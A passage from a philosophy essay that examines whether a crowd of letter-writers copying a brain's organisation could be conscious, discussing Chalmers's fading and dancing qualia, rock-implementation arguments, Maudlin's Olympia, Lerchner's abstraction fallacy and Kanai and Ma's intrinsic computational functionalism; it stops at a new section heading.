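The argument depends on the subject's judgements staying the same. Every part of Joe's brain does what the original would have done, so if making a judgement is a matter of how the brain functions, Joe judges that he sees bright red as well as saying so. If his experience has faded, he is awake, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that Joe's experience never faded, in which case Robot is conscious too. He contrasts Joe with someone falling asleep, whose abilities fade along with his experience and who doesn't judge that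 he is wide awake.

Searle suggested that the judgements might not stay the same. In his version, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, tries to say so, and hears his own voice announce that he sees a red object. He would be right about his experience but unable to report it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could have the horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they always did, and Searle can't mean that the chips are thinking it.

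People often give a weaker version of this argument. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out this version, in which replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so consciousness stays the same however many times the step is repeated. By the same reasoning, a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains we remove. Chalmers avoids this mistake. He allows that experience might fade gradually, then gives a separate reason to doubt it, which is that Joe would be enormously wrong about his own experience.

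### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, it shows only that a duplicate has experiences, not that they match the original's. A silicon duplicate might see blue where the person sees red. The people at stages between the two would see intermediate colours just as vividly, and none of them would be as badly wrong about their experiences as Joe.

To rule this out, Chalmers considers the brain after the surgeon replaces each tenth of it with silicon. Ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue, so at least one step must produce a difference that a person would notice if they experienced both colours. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system before this step sees red and the system after it sees blue. They differ only in one circuit, neural in the first and silicon in the second. The surgeon gives the first system the silicon circuit as a backup, with a switch that controls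 which circuit is connected to the rest of the brain. As someone flips the switch back and forth, the apple on the desk looks red to the system, then blue, then red again.

The person notices nothing, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain. For the fading argument, Joe's judgements must match the original's at a given moment. The dancing argument also requires memory and comparison to keep working normally, so that the person stares at the apple, sees it change colour, and judges that it has looked the same throughout. Chalmers thought in 1995 that this was even harder to accept than Joe's mistake, though Mogensen notes that by 2010 Chalmers considered the fading argument stronger. The switch can't control too much of the brain at once. If it replaced half, someone might reasonably say that flipping it creates a new person, who has nothing to compare the new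 colour with.

Chalmers points out that we already know the subject would report that the apple stayed red if somebody carried out the experiment. He thinks such a report would be hard to dispute. But the subject would give the same report whether or not the colours danced, so it couldn't help anyone tell whether they had.

### From chips to letters

Neither argument depends on the replacements being silicon chips. Chalmers also imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who do the same job, and says they could be normal-sized and outside the body if radio links connected them to the right places. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a useful halfway stage, in which tiny implants only relay signals and a software simulation does the neurons' work. People with radios could then replace the computer, each doing the work of one neuron. If experience doesn't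 fade when chips replace neurons, it is hard to see why it should fade when people replace them.

Real people would be too slow, however, because nobody can add up a set of signals and respond within a millisecond. The living neurons around the first few volunteers would keep firing before the volunteers had finished, so the mixed brain would no longer work as the original did. With one round of post a day, the crowd would run about 86 million times slower than a brain. If its robot body dropped a cup, the crowd couldn't react before the cup hit the floor.

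The series can still reach the crowd by a longer route. The surgeon replaces all the neurons with chips that run at normal speed, and then engineers slow every chip down by the same factor. After that, people can replace the slow chips one at a time, since each person has a day to do what a chip used to do in a millisecond. Slowing the chips doesn't replace any of them, so this step needs a new premise, that slowing a conscious system evenly doesn't take away its experience. The robot's surroundings also have to slow down, unless clerks simulate them by working out what its eyes would receive.

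Chalmers admits that the dancing argument leaves a gap here, because a slow circuit can't replace a fast one in a working brain. He thinks it would be arbitrary if changing the speed altered experience when no other change could. The fading argument helps more, since engineers could slow the chips gradually, and halving their speed twenty-seven times would be more than enough to match the pace of people passing letters. If experience faded along the way, some slowed person would be as wrong about their own experience as Joe is about his.

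This argument works only if a slowed brain keeps the same functional organisation. Chalmers's definition allows that, because it covers which states lead to which but not how long they last. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, thinks speed matters more than that definition allows, because what many mental states do depends on how quickly they lead to a response and on their timing relative to other processes and the environment. But if the surroundings slow down too, all those relative timings stay the same. Only people who tie experience to processes with a fixed speed, such as certain brain rhythms, would still have a reason to reject the premise.

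Chalmers extends the series to a single clerk. Members of the crowd take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each part's state, until one person does all the work. He says the same reasoning applies if the marks on paper preserve the original causal organisation. That condition is much harder to establish than it was for the chips, because the marks affect one another only through the clerk.

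Michael Tye thinks that a person with a brain full of chips would stay conscious but that Block's crowd is no more conscious than a large corporation, according to Ian Phillips's review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, a 2019 collection. Tye concludes that a system's history matters as well as its organisation. Phillips answers that the comparison with a corporation is unconvincing if the crowd has one member for every neuron. History also seems a poor way to separate the cases, because if people had taken over from someone's neurons one at a time, the resulting crowd would presumably have the same sort of history as the person with the chips.

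### Why the crowd would say that it feels pain

If the crowd copied a person faithfully, the robot it controlled would insist that it felt pain, and it would do so for the same internal reasons as that person. If the person was philosophically minded, the robot would add that the pain had a felt quality that no description of letters could capture.

Suppose a person is conscious and a simulation of their brain isn't. If introspection responds only to what the two share, as the reader of Mogensen's essay argued, then their beliefs about experience arise in the same way, yet the person's are true and the simulation's are false. The reader concludes that it would be a surprising coincidence if ours happened to be the true ones.

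How surprising it would be depends on what effects experience has. Some philosophers, called epiphenomenalists, think experience is a by-product of the brain with no effects of its own. If they are right, experience doesn't help cause our reports about it, and it is hard to explain why even our own reports are true. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) argues against them with a case in which a computer circuit replaces one region of the brain. If the circuit couldn't support consciousness, the person might lose some experiences while the brain kept working as before. According to the paper, that seems contradictory because people can normally tell whether they based a decision on something they consciously experienced or on a gut feeling.

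Someone who thinks pain is a certain kind of neural activity has a better answer. In a person, that activity causes the words "my tooth hurts", so the pain causes the report. In the crowd, on this view, letters cause the same words and there is no pain. Similarly, two people might apply the same chemical test to two lumps of metal, one gold and the other an imitation good enough to pass. Both say "gold", and the one who has gold isn't right by coincidence, because the gold caused the result. But neither of them can tell from the test whether the metal is gold or a good imitation. Anyone who gives this answer has to accept that introspection is limited in the same way, which is uncomfortable but not absurd.

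The coincidence argument can also lead us to doubt our own experience rather than credit the crowd with it. As the same reader mentions, Chalmers set it out in 2018 as an argument for illusionism, the view that experience only seems to have a special felt quality. If our brains would make us believe in that quality whether or not it existed, our own belief may be false too. The argument gives us a reason to treat ourselves and the crowd alike, but not a reason to think that both feel pain.

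### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Block thinks the replacement arguments beg the question. As Godfrey-Smith (2023) explains the charge in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, even if new hardware made no difference to behaviour, we couldn't infer that experience hadn't changed, because whether it can change in such a case is the question at issue. This isn't quite fair to Chalmers, who also relies on the claim that a rational person whose mind is working properly can't be so badly wrong about their own experience.

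Mogensen reports a sharper version of Block's objection, aimed at that claim. Chalmers says nothing in Joe is malfunctioning, because all his parts do what the original's did. But when Joe introspects, he is wrong about almost everything he experiences, and most people would call that a malfunction. If Chalmers counts something as a malfunction only when it changes the functional organisation, he has assumed that nothing else matters. Mogensen agrees that this is a weak point, though he finds Joe's situation so odd that he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument.

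Some real people are also badly wrong about their own condition. Block cites patients who deny that one side of their body is paralysed, and people with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that something has gone wrong with how such patients form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. The cases do differ in that way, but the rule that rational people are right about their experiences rests on observing human beings, all of whom have living neurons, so we can't use it to tell whether someone who had lost half of theirs would still be right.

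Chalmers adds that if a change of material could alter experience without our noticing, our own experiences might be changing all the time, since the molecules in our brains are constantly changing. A biological theorist can answer that a neuron with some new molecules is still a neuron. Chalmers claims only that rejecting his principle has consequences that are harder to accept than people expected, not that he has proved it. Joe's case does seem hard to accept.

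### How exact can a copy be?

Chalmers's surgeon replaces neurons with parts that do exactly what the neurons did. Godfrey-Smith doubts that the idea of an exact match makes sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. A chip may respond a millisecond late, or two chips may be slightly less well synchronised than the neurons they replaced. These small differences will accumulate as the surgeon replaces more neurons, so Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to expect experience to stay the same.

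Cao explains why brains are especially hard to copy. Neurons do much more than send all-or-nothing spikes, and evolution has tangled up how they process information with how they stay alive. For example, nitric oxide carries signals by spreading through the tissue, and cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses. Perhaps only something very like a brain could do all the same things. Cao notes that this is compatible with organisational invariance, which is about what a functional duplicate would experience, not whether anyone could build one from other materials.

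According to Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers answers the problem of exactness by arguing that brains are noisy. Suppose a neuron can respond to a certain input anywhere between 9 and 11 milliseconds later. A chip that responds after 10 milliseconds does something the neuron itself might have done. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change every time they act, so the rules they follow keep shifting. Comparing single responses therefore misses differences that build up over time.

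Godfrey-Smith is probably right that a copy and its original would drift apart. But people's brains differ from one another by far more than a few milliseconds, and all of those people are conscious. The fading argument doesn't need an exact copy either. If Joe sees pale pink but insists that the uniforms are bright red, he is badly mistaken even if his chips are slightly out of step. To show that a near-duplicate feels nothing, a critic would have to show that it lacks something experience depends on. Godfrey-Smith has candidates in mind, but he agrees that the inexactness of copies doesn't by itself show that biological details matter.

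### Mogensen's way out

Mogensen offers a way to deny that Robot is conscious without making Joe wrong about his colours. He compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no fact of the matter about whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether the activity counts as brain activity. It is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all, but he doesn't have a pale version of it. No definitely conscious person is wrong about what they experience at any stage, and there is no duller experience for a switch to turn on and off.

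This works only if there are borderline cases of consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that there are, but Chalmers and many others find the idea hard to accept. Mogensen points out that animals evolved by small steps from creatures that presumably felt nothing. He also thinks insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question against anyone who believes consciousness is a kind of brain activity, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague.

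Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. If they are right, replacing one particular neuron would end a vivid experience. Mogensen argues that this needn't be mysterious. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no longer a sentence to read.

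Mogensen's other assumption, that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole, is easier to doubt. He needs it because the surgeon could first replace only the neurons that deal with vision. You would then expect Joe to keep his headache and still hear the crowd but stop experiencing colour without noticing, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds incredible. If the assumption is right, hearing can't carry on as before while sight alone disappears. Mogensen admits that the assumption is controversial, though Chalmers accepts a version of it. Some scientists reject it because they think activity confined to the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But people may not be able to report such activity, which gives those scientists their own reason to doubt that people are always right about what they experience.

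Mogensen shows that someone can consistently believe that experience requires neurons, which removes an obstacle to denying that the crowd is conscious. But he doesn't show that experience does require neurons, so his reply isn't evidence that the crowd lacks consciousness.

### Near-duplicates and simple systems

The replacement arguments give a reason to think that a crowd is conscious if it closely copies a whole brain and its surroundings are slow enough for it to keep up. This is the kind of reason Block said functionalists needed to give. The arguments are not proof, and for the letter version they also need the premise about speed. But anyone who is sure that such a crowd feels nothing should be able to say where in the series of replacements experience disappears, and why nobody notices.

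The replacement argument does not extend to simple systems, because each replacement has to preserve the organisation of something that was conscious to begin with. If the surgeon removed neurons without replacing them, the patient's organisation would change, and memory, speech and judgement would be lost too. Experience could then fade without anyone being wrong about it. Chalmers says something similar happens as we move back through evolution from people to trilobites. Ten people exchanging letters do not have a person's organisation, so no series of replacements that preserve organisation leads from a person to them. Chalmers also leaves open which kinds of organisation give rise to experience. His principle would imply that functional duplicates of any conscious ten-part system were conscious too, but it does not help us find such a system in the first place.

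## When does a physical process count as carrying out a computation?

The arguments about the crowd and the clerk depend on the assumption that people following rulebooks would have a brain's organisation or carry out its computation. Some philosophers think this assumption is true but trivial, because on the simplest account of what it takes to carry out a computation, a rock carries out every computation.

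### Labelling a rock

A physical system implements a computation when it carries that computation out. The simplest account requires only a function f that labels physical states with states of a program. Suppose the laws of physics take the system from state p to state p′, and the program goes from state A to state A′. The system implements that step if f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a system small enough to write out in full. It has two parts, each holding a 0 or a 1, and it receives a 0 or a 1 from outside at every step. Two people, Ann and Ben, could play it by post. Anyone whose digit is 1 sends the other a blank letter, and an outsider sometimes sends one to Ben as well. The next morning, Ann sets her digit to 1 if she has a letter and to 0 if she hasn't. Ben sets his to 1 if he has exactly one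 letter, and to 0 if he has none or two. In symbols:

x′ = y and y′ = x ⊕ u

Here x is Ann's digit, y is Ben's, u is 1 when the outsider writes, and ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two digits is 1.

Now leave a rock outside during four days of warming weather and take its temperature each noon.

| Day | Rock | Ann and Ben, with an outside letter every day | Ann and Ben, with no outside letters |
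|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 °C | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 14 °C | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 17 °C | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 19 °C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

If 12 °C means "Ann 0, Ben 0", 14 °C means "Ann 0, Ben 1", and so on down the third column, the rock has gone through the first run step by step. If we use the labels in the last column instead, the same rock has gone through the second run. This also works for longer runs, because a rock is always changing slightly and so has as many successive states as any run needs.

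Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Searle similarly wrote that, by the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program.

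J. Mark Bishop's "Dancing with Pixies" argument uses this result against computational theories of consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) restates it as a reduction to absurdity. Suppose a robot is conscious because of the program it runs. Over a fixed period with known inputs, the robot just goes through a sequence of states, and a rock goes through the same sequence if its states are suitably labeled. If going through that sequence is enough for experience, the rock has the robot's experiences, and everyone else's as well. Bishop therefore rejects the claim that running a program is enough. A computational functionalist who wants to count the crowd as conscious but not the rock has to require more of implementation than a set of labels.

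### What would have happened otherwise

The rock matches only the run that took place. If no outside letter had come on the third day, Ann and Ben would both have held a 1 on the fourth, because each would have received one letter. If a cloudy day stands for the missing letter, the rock would have to stay at 17 °C, the temperature labelled "Ann 1, Ben 1", to match. But it might well cool to 16 °C, which has no label.

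In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers admits that we can label a rock's states so that it counts as following the program, if the labels apply to the system as a whole. Suppose somebody chisels a long mark in the rock on days when an outside letter comes and a short one on days when it doesn't. Each possible history then leaves the rock in a different state, and we can label that state with the digits Ann and Ben would have reached after the same history. Under these labels, the marked rock would count as having followed the program whatever letters came.

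Chalmers therefore adds a condition about parts. In a slightly simplified form, a physical system P implements a computation M with parts S₁ to Sₙ if we can divide P into n separate parts and map the physical states of each part to states of the corresponding part of M, so that the following holds for every rule of M, and not just for the rules used in one run:

(I, S₁, …, Sₙ) → (S′₁, …, S′ₙ, O)

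If P's parts were in states that map to S₁, …, Sₙ, and P were receiving an input that maps to I, this would reliably cause its parts to enter states that map to S′₁, …, S′ₙ and P to produce an output that maps to O.

Ann and Ben have four possible combinations of digits and two possible inputs, so the condition covers eight transitions. The run in the third column uses only three of them. The marked rock fails the condition because it doesn't have one part that represents Ann and another that represents Ben. Using a separate marked rock for each of them also fails, because Ben's rock has no effect on Ann's. If Ann's rock has a history on which Ben would now hold a 0, but Ben's rock has a different history on which he holds a 1, then Ann's next digit should be 1, since Ben is writing to her. Her rock goes to 0 instead.

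The crowd version meets the condition. If each of its 86 billion members could only be firing or silent, the crowd would have 2 to the power of 86 billion possible states, and the condition applies to all of them. Nobody has to arrange each transition separately, because every member has a rule for responding to whatever letters arrive, and together these rules determine the crowd's next state from any starting state. Lost letters and careless members make the crowd less reliable, but the condition can allow for some noise, as it would have to for brains too.

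A recorded exchange of letters fails this condition, as it failed Block's requirement about different inputs. If Ann and Ben follow a script of the run in the third column, they end up with a 1 and a 0 on the fourth day even if the outsider forgets to write on the third day. Kanai and Ma give a similar example, a "trace player" that shows the stored outputs of one run and ignores its inputs.

The single clerk is harder to exclude than the recording, because he would have written something different on the next page if the ledger had contained a different number. Chalmers's condition requires only that the transitions happen reliably, not that one page affect another directly. Someone who excludes the clerk therefore needs a further requirement, such as that a system's parts interact without his help.

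### Machinery that never moves

Chalmers's condition makes consciousness depend partly on things that never happen. Tim Maudlin, in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), thinks this can't be right. He designs a machine called Olympia around a single run of a program that is supposed to produce experience. Olympia's memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty, arranged in the order in which the run will need them. A simple mechanism moves along the row, filling some troughs and emptying others, so at this stage the machine only replays a recording of the run.

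Maudlin then connects standby machinery that would take over and run the program correctly if any trough were in an unexpected state. With this machinery, Olympia would respond correctly to any input, so she implements the program. But on the planned run every trough is as expected, so the standby machinery never moves. If we jam it, Olympia no longer implements the program, although every drop of water moves as before. Maudlin assumes that two systems with exactly the same physical activity have the same experiences, if they have any. It follows that whether Olympia is conscious can't depend on whether she implements the program.

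We can build a version of Olympia out of the postal system. One postman walks a fixed route along a street, raising and lowering flags according to a recording of the crowd's activity. At each house, an alarm would wake the full crowd if a flag were in the wrong position, but no flag ever is. According to a computational functionalist who relies on Chalmers's condition alone, this system could have a toothache while the crowd sleeps behind unlocked doors, but not if somebody had locked the doors, because the crowd could not then respond to an alarm.

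Derek Shiller's *Bomb Threats for Functionalists* uses bombs to raise the problem. Suppose a working crowd has a bomb in its sorting office, wired to explode if any letter deviates from what will actually happen today. Every letter goes as predicted, so the bomb does nothing. But if the input had been different, the crowd would have blown up instead of responding. Read literally, Chalmers's condition implies that the crowd isn't carrying out the brain's computation while the bomb is armed. It is very hard to believe that disarming a bomb nobody noticed could make the crowd feel a toothache.

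Functionalists can answer the bomb case by comparing it to a wine glass packed in foam. The glass wouldn't break if you dropped it, but it is still fragile, because fragility depends on the glass and not on what surrounds it. Similarly, the members' rulebooks and habits still equip them to respond to other letters, even though the bomb would interrupt them. The comparison also helps with Olympia, whose standby crowd could respond to other inputs but doesn't raise and lower the flags. If we require that the same parts that carry out the actual run be equipped to respond differently, Olympia doesn't meet the requirement, with or without her standby machinery, but the ordinary crowd does.

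Bishop's reply to Chalmers, *Counterfactuals Cannot Count* (2002), is harder to answer because the changes happen inside the system. If a robot's inputs are known in advance, an engineer can replace the choices in its program, one at a time, with the steps it will take. The robot does the same things at every stage, but it ends up following a fixed list. In the crowd, we would edit the rulebooks one at a time, replacing "if your total passes 4, write to these addresses" with "write to these addresses on Tuesday". Bishop asks when the experience is supposed to disappear, the same question Chalmers asked about replacing neurons with chips.

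Chalmers's replacements, however, preserve the organisation at every step, while Bishop's edits remove it. A member with an edited rulebook posts a letter because it is Tuesday, not because of the letters on the mat. The two series therefore differ in what causes what during the actual run, as well as in what would have happened otherwise. As more members stop responding to one another, a functionalist can say that the crowd's judgements fade together with any experience, and that the robot's complaints about its tooth become mere behaviour. That seems to me the right answer for functionalists, but it requires them to treat causation as more than a sequence of events. If causation consists in facts about what would have happened otherwise, then Maudlin's premise is false, because some things that never happen do matter.

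### A table with every answer

A lookup table shows why the condition about parts matters even when a system would respond properly to every input. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass for an intelligent speaker, but Block thinks it has no intelligence.

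The postal version is a librarian with one card for every possible history of letters received and sent. She finds the card that matches the history so far and posts the reply on it. Such a library is finite, but too large to build. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* uses a limit of 10²⁰ bits for an exchange between two people. There are 2 to the power of 10²⁰ strings of that length, a number with about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has about 81. The crowd's rulebooks are under no such physical limit, because they grow with the number of neurons and connections, not the number of possible conversations.

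Size alone doesn't explain why the library shouldn't count, since a philosopher can always imagine a larger universe. Kanai and Ma explain it by looking at what the outputs leave out. In an earlier theory, which they call Canonical Functionalism, they treated two inner states x and y as the same if they led to the same outputs whatever happened next. If bₓ(w) is the output after the system starts in state x and receives a sequence of inputs w, the condition is:

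x and y are equivalent if and only if bₓ(w) = b_y(w) for every possible w

This needs no observer to interpret the states, once somebody has settled what counts as an input or an output. But a complete lookup table satisfies it as well as a brain does. Kanai and Ma now consider the theory incomplete, and their comparison also includes what happens when the system's inner parts are changed and read. For example, you can change Ben's digit to 1 by hand and see whether Ann has a 1 the next day. Nothing in the library corresponds to Ben's digit, although an interpreter could assign some of the cards to "Ben 1" and others to "Ben 0". A library reorganised so that changing one part had the right effects on the others would no longer be a mere table.

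The test also distinguishes Ann and Ben from a version in which new people take over at new addresses every day, each setting a digit only once. The outputs match for as many days as there are people, but to hold Ben's digit at 1 we would have to interfere with a different person each morning. Kanai and Ma leave open whether consciousness requires lasting parts. They point out that inner workings matter to experience according to most theories of consciousness, and that a definition of implementation that ignored inner workings would rule those theories out from the start, but they don't prove that inner workings matter.

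### Lerchner and the mapmaker

Chalmers's condition assumes that a system's physical states fall into groups, such as "Ben has a letter" and "Ben has none". In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner argues that no physical system groups its own states in the required sense. He works at Google DeepMind but states in the paper that its conclusions aren't his employer's (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

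Lerchner starts from the function f, which connects physical states p to concepts A. The physical states are voltages or marks on paper, with no meaning of their own. He thinks only a living creature that has had experiences can form concepts such as red or pain, by picking out what those experiences have in common. The function must therefore exist in the mind of such a creature, which he calls a mapmaker. A transistor can settle at a stable voltage on its own, but he thinks only a mapmaker can take the further step of treating slightly different voltages as one symbol, "1", which he calls alphabetization.

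He illustrates this with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series can represent a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of share prices. Nothing about the voltages makes one key the correct one, so Lerchner concludes that computation is a description people give of a physical process, not something the process does by itself. On his account, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious creatures form concepts, and only then can there be computation. He therefore thinks computation can't explain consciousness, whereas functionalists believe that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness.

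Lerchner anticipates the objection, made by some functionalists, that consciousness might emerge from a sufficiently complex computation as wetness emerges from water molecules. He answers that wetness emerges from what the molecules physically do, whereas a computation is only a description. Others say that a robot's symbols get their meaning through its cameras and limbs. Lerchner replies that this connects symbols to objects, but the controller still works on numbers produced by a scale that somebody chose, so it has gained data and not experience. He extends the argument to analog machines, because the angle of a clock's hands means three o'clock only to someone who reads it that way.

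Lerchner also rejects Piccinini's account, on which a mechanism's own workings determine its digits without reference to meaning. He thinks this account hides its reliance on a mapmaker, because someone still has to decide which physical states count as the same digit. He answers the fading qualia argument by saying that a chip which copies only a neuron's electrical signals removes the living chemistry that experience needs, so experience loses its physical basis rather than fading. This answer doesn't explain what Joe, with half his neurons replaced, would experience while praising the bright uniforms. It also depends on a claim about living chemistry that an argument about symbols can't establish.

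The letter-passing crowd is an awkward example for Lerchner because its members are mapmakers, the experiencing people he requires to treat physical marks as symbols. A member does this when she reads a handwritten "3" and adds it to her total. Lerchner says that a logic gate switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold, not because something hurts. In the crowd, however, what a mark means to its reader helps cause the next letter. On his view, the crowd as a whole still has no experience. The members read the symbols as numbers, and nobody reads them as pain, except perhaps the engineers who designed the exchange. If sorting machines replaced the members, Lerchner would have to say that any computation now depended on someone interpreting the machines.

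Lerchner is right that no symbol means pain without a mind to give it that meaning, but functionalists don't need the letters to mean pain to anyone. They claim that experience depends on which events in the crowd cause which others, and those facts are the same whether people or sorting machines handle the post. Lerchner's argument defeats the view that experience comes from interpreted symbols. To defeat functionalism, he would also have to show that a system's causal organisation exists only in a description. The melody example doesn't show this, because it covers only one series of states and leaves out what the device would do if someone disturbed it.

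### Taking away the labels

Kanai and Ma wrote a companion paper that answers Lerchner at length. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that labels depend on observers and argue that a different kind of computational fact doesn't. They think any computational property that could matter to consciousness must meet two criteria:

- **C1, belonging to the system itself.** Whether the system has the property must not depend on anyone's labels, and must stay the same if we rename its states while leaving their causal relations alone.
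- **C2, causal organisation under intervention.** The system's parts must constrain one another, and changing them must produce the characteristic effects of that organisation.

Ma and Kanai don't offer these criteria as sufficient for consciousness. One of their examples is a Hopfield network, a set of simple connected nodes that settles into one of several stored patterns. If you disturb one node slightly, the others restore it, but a larger disturbance moves the whole network into another pattern. Renaming the nodes changes none of this, so the network meets both criteria. They still don't consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness, because it has no model of itself and doesn't make information available throughout a larger system. A strip of two metals that bends as it warms meets C1 but fails C2, because at that level of description it has only one variable, so it has no parts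 that constrain one another.

Relabelling a system's states can change which computation we say it performs. Suppose Clara posts a letter if and only if she has received letters from both of her neighbours. If a letter counts as 1, she computes AND. If the absence of a letter counts as 1, she computes OR, because her output is 1 whenever at least one input is. Both descriptions are right about everything she would do, so Chalmers's condition doesn't rule out either one. A theory on which AND produced experience and OR didn't would make experience depend on how we label the letters. C1 excludes such a theory, but it still allows experience to depend on what the two descriptions share, which is that Clara needs letters from both neighbours before she posts one.

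Ma and Kanai think Lerchner conflates different kinds of choice. Calling a letter "1" or "0" is arbitrary, and no experiment could show that it was the wrong name. Someone who studies the crowd also has to choose its boundary, which variables to follow, and how to disturb it, and these choices can be mistaken. For example, if you followed the colour of the envelopes and predicted that changing it would change who wrote next, a test would show that it doesn't. Once these choices are made well, the researcher still has to decide how finely to describe the system, for instance by individual members or by whole towns. Ma and Kanai say that the system's responses to being disturbed settle this, because one level of description will capture them best.

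A recipient in the letter-passing crowd may respond the same way to a creased letter and a smooth one, or to one posted at nine and one posted at five. Nobody outside the crowd has to group these letters together, because they have the same effect on what she does next. Similarly, if two of Lerchner's voltages, 2.0 and 2.1 volts, both leave the next transistor switched on, the difference between them has no effect there, and that is a fact about the circuit. Lerchner accepts that physical systems settle into stable states, so his objection must be that stability isn't meaning. That is correct, but the intrinsic account of computation doesn't require meaning.

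Bishop and Nasuto agree with Lerchner. They don't think mechanistic accounts such as Piccinini's avoid the problem, because the physical facts alone don't determine how to divide up a system's states, where to draw its boundary, or how to match it to a computation. They also think consciousness requires a system's states to matter to the system itself, and that even a well-chosen mechanism wouldn't ensure this. They distinguish a signal, which only has effects, from a symbol, which means something. By that standard, blank letters are signals, regardless of what the people posting them are thinking.

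Their best point is the one about boundaries, and Ma and Kanai partly concede it. Ma and Kanai claim only that the right level of description is independent of observers once someone has chosen the boundary and variables well, and they offer no rule by which the system itself determines that choice. The crowd might or might not include the postal service, the robot, or the outsider who writes to Ben, and several of these boundaries may predict the letters equally well. Ma and Kanai also admit that researchers can choose between different measures of the best level, depending on what they take consciousness to be.

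Having no rule for where to draw a system's boundary is a serious gap in a theory meant to identify conscious systems, but it doesn't revive the argument that a rock carries out every computation. Someone who draws the boundary around the crowd and someone who includes the postal service may disagree about how many conscious systems there are, or which one has a toothache. But both describe causal relations that exist, and neither can make four warm days count as a toothache by labeling them differently.

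### Would it only be a simulation?

The most common objection to the idea that a crowd copying a brain would be conscious is that a simulation isn't the real thing. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Lerchner gives the example of photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate perfectly without making any sugar. He also points to mechanical hearts, which pump blood but don't release the hormones a living heart releases. By the same reasoning, the crowd would model a toothache without anyone having one.

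Kanai and Ma distinguish four relations that are confused in this objection. In an *external simulation*, an observer uses one system's states to represent another's, as when a forecaster reads numbers as air pressures. *Implementation* requires the system's states to follow the computation's rules across the relevant inputs and disturbances. *Intrinsic realisation* also requires those states to be real causal distinctions in the system, not groupings devised by an observer. *Duplication* also reproduces the relevant physical make-up. A crowd of letter writers doesn't duplicate a brain, but the objection depends on an unargued assumption that only a duplicate could be conscious.

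Whether copying a process's organisation is enough to reproduce it depends on the process. If Ann, Ben and a few thousand others imitate a pocket calculator, they really add, because addition doesn't require any particular material. Rain has to consist of water, so imitating a storm wouldn't produce any. Ma and Kanai make this point about Lerchner's example, in which a simulation makes no sugar because it lacks the necessary chemistry. Consciousness may require chemistry too, or it may require only a certain causal organisation, and we can't tell which from this example.

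Kanai and Ma state exactly what a system must preserve if organisation is what counts. Let B be the brain and M the candidate, and let Δ give the state that follows when a system in state s undergoes an intervention a in surroundings ω. There must be a one-to-one translation h from the brain's states, interventions and surroundings to the candidate's, such that:

h(Δ_B(s, a, ω)) = Δ_M(h(s), h(a), h(ω))

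Disturbing the brain, waiting, and translating the resulting state into a state of the candidate must give the same answer as translating the brain's initial state, disturbing the candidate in the corresponding way, and waiting. Readings of the inner parts must also match, and the states on both sides must be the systems' own. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on organisation of this kind, any system that meets these conditions has whatever consciousness-relevant properties the brain has, even if people call it a simulation. Their definitions cover only systems with a finite number of states that change in discrete steps, without randomness, whereas real brains are noisy.

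The result depends almost entirely on the "if". It doesn't show that consciousness depends only on organisation, and Kanai and Ma don't claim that it does. But it does show that saying "it's only a simulation" isn't enough to establish that the crowd isn't conscious. A critic also has to name something the brain has and the crowd lacks.

Translating a brain's workings into a crowd's letter-passing helps show what the crowd might lack, because the translation has to cover every intervention that bears on experience. Making one neuron fire with an electrode corresponds to handing one member enough letters to pass the threshold. Altering the electric field around a million neurons has no such counterpart unless the members' rulebooks describe what the field would do. With those rules, the letters can change in the right way, but passing them still doesn't create a field of that shape. Whether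 the translation is then complete depends on whether the field matters to experience only through its effects on firing or itself carries experience.

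## Must the working parts of a conscious system hold together physically?

A brain is a single piece of tissue, and most of its neurons stay in place for a lifetime. The letter-passing crowd may be spread across a continent, and in the single clerk's version the neurons are entries in a ledger. A functionalist who accepts that a copy of the brain's organisation can be conscious might still require the copy, or each of its working parts, to hold together physically. With a good reason for this requirement, they could deny that the clerk's system feels a toothache, and perhaps that the crowd does, without giving up functionalism.

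### Putnam's swarm of bees

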